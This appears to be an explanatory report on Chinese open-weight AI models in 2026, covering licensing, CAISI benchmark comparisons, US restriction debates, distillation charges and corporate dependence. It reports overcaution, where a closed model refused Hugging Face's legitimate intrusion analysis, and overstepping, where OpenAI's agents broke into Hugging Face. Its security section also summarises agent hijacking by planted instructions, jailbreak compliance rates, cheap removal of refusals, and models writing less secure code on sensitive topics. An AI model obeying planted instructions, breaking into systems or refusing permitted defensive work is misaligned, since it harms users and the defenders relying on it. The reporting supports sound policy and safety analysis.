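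Open weights also help with trust, because foreign customers who don't want to send data to China can host the model themselves. American companies with closed models have less need to offer this, because their foreign customers are more used to American cloud services.

Export controls may have strengthened these motives. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model code projects to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones. Developers may have been moving toward technology that Washington can't cut off, but Chinese companies were also releasing better models in those years, which could explain the increase. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls.

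The Chinese state has endorsed openness in general terms. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" in its 2025 "AI Plus" policy. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

Webster doesn't read Xi's speech as a commitment to open weights, though some observers did, and the text supports him. Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could stop any release, so it evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because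 the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely to change it.

### Closed models and stricter licenses

Companies have begun to hold some models back without any order from Beijing. In August 2026 Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised to publish its weights the following week. Forkast called it the first Chinese open-weight model of its class. Alibaba released its successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November only as a hosted service, although Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller open versions were coming soon. Withholding the weights was Alibaba's usual practice for the Max line, and Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max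 without open weights*, contrasted the release with earlier Qwen flagships.

Alibaba had already done something similar with video. It released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video model under Apache 2.0 but sold version 2.5 and later versions only through its cloud. AI Central linked the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. The change makes sense for a company that sells computing, because rival clouds can host an open model and charge less for it.

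Licenses have tightened for the same reason. Moonshot's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 was the MIT license plus a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. The license for Kimi K3 a year later dropped the MIT label, as Willison (2026) noted. It requires a separate agreement for any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Interconnected pointed out that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. Alibaba set a similar threshold of $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max, covering businesses that sell access to models or AI work assistants, but kept Apache 2.0 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

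These terms mainly affect companies that would compete with the developer, and a hospital or factory that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff doesn't need the separate agreement. Some leading models remain unrestricted. In October 2026 Lambert listed DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, though GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Chinese companies still publish most of the strongest open models, but they increasingly decide model by model how open to be.

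### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published the most detailed government measurement of the gap between Chinese and American models in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, on nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
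| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
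| All fields | Estimated ability, in points | 800 | 1260 | 999 | 749 |

In contest mathematics, V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It fell far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles; PortBench, which tests rewriting command-line programs in another language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles used here aren't public either.

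To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the values of θ and δ that best explained all the results, giving each field equal weight, and then converted ability into points. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

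GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800. If every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, this 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, they would be about 14 times as high. V4 Pro would therefore solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and nearly 60 percent of those that GPT-5.5 solves 95 percent of the time. Benchmark averages make the gap look smaller because they include many tasks that both models solve or both fail.

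CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed the model roughly on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference. It came mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected its own, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tasks that a developer could not have trained on.

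The eight-month figure is best treated as approximate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated the full score from those. V4 Pro did poorly on the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, which together carry about two-fifths of the weight because each is the only test in its field. The formula also gives each model a single level of ability, which describes V4 Pro badly because it is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI's agent software and token limits may suit some models better than others, and CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

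In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object more generally to using one set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was designed. All four models scored at least 90 percent on the mathematics tests, for example, so these tests can hardly distinguish a leading model from one a year older. Even so, V4 Pro did worst on the tests that were hardest to prepare for, so the eight-month estimate of the gap is a better guide than the two-month one to how it would handle unfamiliar work.

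CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for input, $1.74 per million tokens compared with $0.75, but less for output, $3.48 compared with $4.50. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This is a modest advantage, much smaller than the one R1 had over o1. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which may have eliminated the advantage on its own service. Other companies can still host the model and set their own prices.

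### Other estimates and the position in December 2026

Most other estimates are smaller. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put open models about four months behind closed ones on average. Mozilla itself estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places in the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader.

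These figures don't directly contradict CAISI's, because CAISI compared the best Chinese model it had tested by spring with the American frontier, while the later rankings include Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 took first place in a blind vote on website code when it appeared, but it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work, so graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63 percent of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

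Raschka's estimates in days come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he counted the days back to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag has gone up and down rather than shrinking steadily.

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model available to the public, had 368, and Ergo had 323. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 by 3 December only because no better open model had come out. Raschka's method leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

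## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable American models. Within days, the Trump administration was again discussing whether to restrict Chinese models.

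Officials had considered several ways to restrict Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive US technology. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all these measures, but some of them had left by the time K3 appeared.

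The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers among the options under discussion in the summer of 2026. After Silicon Valley objected, the administration set these options aside and turned to making American models more competitive.

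The best-known objection was an open letter that Nvidia and 24 other companies signed on 24 July. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that the letter doesn't mention China and none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

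Both sides had money at stake. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then planning to go public, had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Nvidia, on the other side, sells chips to people who run open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the paper that the dispute was mostly about market power, with security added on. In its published position, Anthropic opposed blanket restrictions on open weights but wanted measures against Chinese companies that distill American models.

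### Security and censorship

Some risks come from a model's Chinese origin, because its developer may have trained it to repeat official positions or to behave differently when certain topics come up. Other risks come with any open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it once it is released. Restricting Chinese models alone makes sense only as a response to the first kind of risk.

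CAISI found both kinds when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to be hijacked, meaning that they followed malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

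Only the political slant clearly comes from Chinese origin. The other two weaknesses look more like the result of too little safety work, and a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better on both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. The model also withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

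The comparison of safeguards somewhat favors the American models because CAISI tested them with all their developers' protections on, including separate filters where the developer used them. Those filters are part of a hosted service, so someone who downloads an American open-weight model doesn't get them either.

The British and American testing bodies examined Kimi K3 just before Moonshot released its weights. One test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) simulated an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. On 41 real flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, K3 never produced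 an exploit that gave full control, while the best American models averaged 20.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test provides little evidence about whether K3 could attack well-protected companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

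The gap in hacking ability narrowed soon afterwards. In September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China described the finding in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also reported that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

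These results are a good reason to worry about powerful open-weight models, but a US ban on using Chinese ones would do little to stop attackers, who can download them anywhere. For example, restricting the software American companies use would not have prevented the series of breaches at South Korean banks that the committees cite. In those breaches, which took place in September and October, the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

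A ban could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyze the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The essay proposes that the United States test every highly capable model, American or Chinese, and admit to its market only those that pass. This would address the danger directly if the tests measured what a model can do rather than whether it refuses harmful requests, since users can remove the refusals from open-weight models.

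Restrictions are better justified in government and critical infrastructure, where hidden behavior could do the most damage. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Ordinary coding tests don't include those subjects, so they would miss the problem. The weakness can be dangerous even if nobody intended it, and self-hosting doesn't remove it.

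### Distillation

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models since early 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale and defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

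In a joint advisory on distillation issued on 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published cost for V3 was misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

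The dates they give for DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed:

| Model on the agencies' list | Released |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
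| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The charge could be true of later versions, since DeepSeek kept using the R1 and V3 names for updates, such as R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe. For the original R1, the only plausible sources on the list are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a reasoning model. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the model R1 matched.

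The agencies' charge that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train K3 has a similar problem, because Lambert had already argued that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under Apache 2.0 for anyone to use.

Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models and credits its own innovations. DeepSeek has said that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add such answers on purpose. The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters in November that Beijing opposes politicizing trade and technology issues.

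Nobody outside these companies can measure how much distillation contributed. It can help a lot, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models showed, but R1-Zero learned contest mathematics by trial and reward alone. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was the main reason for their progress.

If the charges are true, barring Americans from using K3 could deter further copying by reducing Moonshot's income, but it wouldn't undo the copying already done. Large American cloud companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, and sanctions would stop them from signing one. DeepSeek's MIT license requires no such agreement, so sanctions would affect the spread of its models less.

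American developers have more direct remedies. The three agencies advise them to detect suspicious use, give suspected distillers less useful answers and share information with one another. Just Security argues that a company with a real claim of theft can take it to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the US market. The company would have to prove its case, which the administration has not yet had to do.

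### Dependence on Chinese developers

The two House committees were most concerned that American companies would come to depend on Chinese AI. They began their investigation in April 2026 and published it on 20 November as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

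1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States lacks a competitive alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to seek payment.
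5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss flaws in their behavior and security.

The company records support the first two findings well. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in sales figures. The second finding had become less true by 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo.

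The fourth finding depends on Beijing's motives. The committees quote a State Council call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who wrote of lasting dependence on Chinese technology. Both statements are evidence of official ambition, but the developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish weights and, more recently, to tighten their licenses.

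The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. Chinese AI models are spreading for the same reasons, and the committees want Washington to act sooner this time.

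Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a cell tower's radio. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could move most other uses almost immediately. A company that hosts a model itself can also keep using it. In July, Beijing was reportedly weighing export restrictions on open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). If it had imposed them, Airbnb's copies of Qwen would have kept working. They would have fallen behind newer models over time, but that would be a serious problem only if nobody else published good ones.

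The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight initiative and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An "AI bill of materials" would show buyers which models a product contains. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always put lower costs ahead of security. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

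### The legal position in December 2026

By late November, the administration had not restricted American companies' use of Chinese open models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, described a milder plan that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing. The plan would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Airbnb responded that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

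The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models also does not restrict Chinese ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

Z.ai's case suggests that the Entity List would have limited effect by itself. The company was already on the list, under its former name Zhipu, when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The list controls what Americans may send to a company, and someone who downloads free weights sends it nothing. A listing can still make it harder for the developer to buy American technology, and cautious companies may stop using its models. But banning the use of published weights would require a different kind of rule.

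Congress has considered narrower measures. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

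The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without special approval, MeriTalk reported. The House committees were still recommending a ban on federal use in November 2026. Two months earlier, Reuters had found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

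Any of these rules would be hard to enforce against derivative models. Anysphere built Composer 2, sold under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognized the base model. Even the companies behind the July open letter concede that modified versions are difficult to trace. A bill of materials would help federal buyers, who can make honest disclosure a condition of a contract. It would help much less when a supplier doesn't know where its model came from or has renamed a Chinese model to hide its origin.
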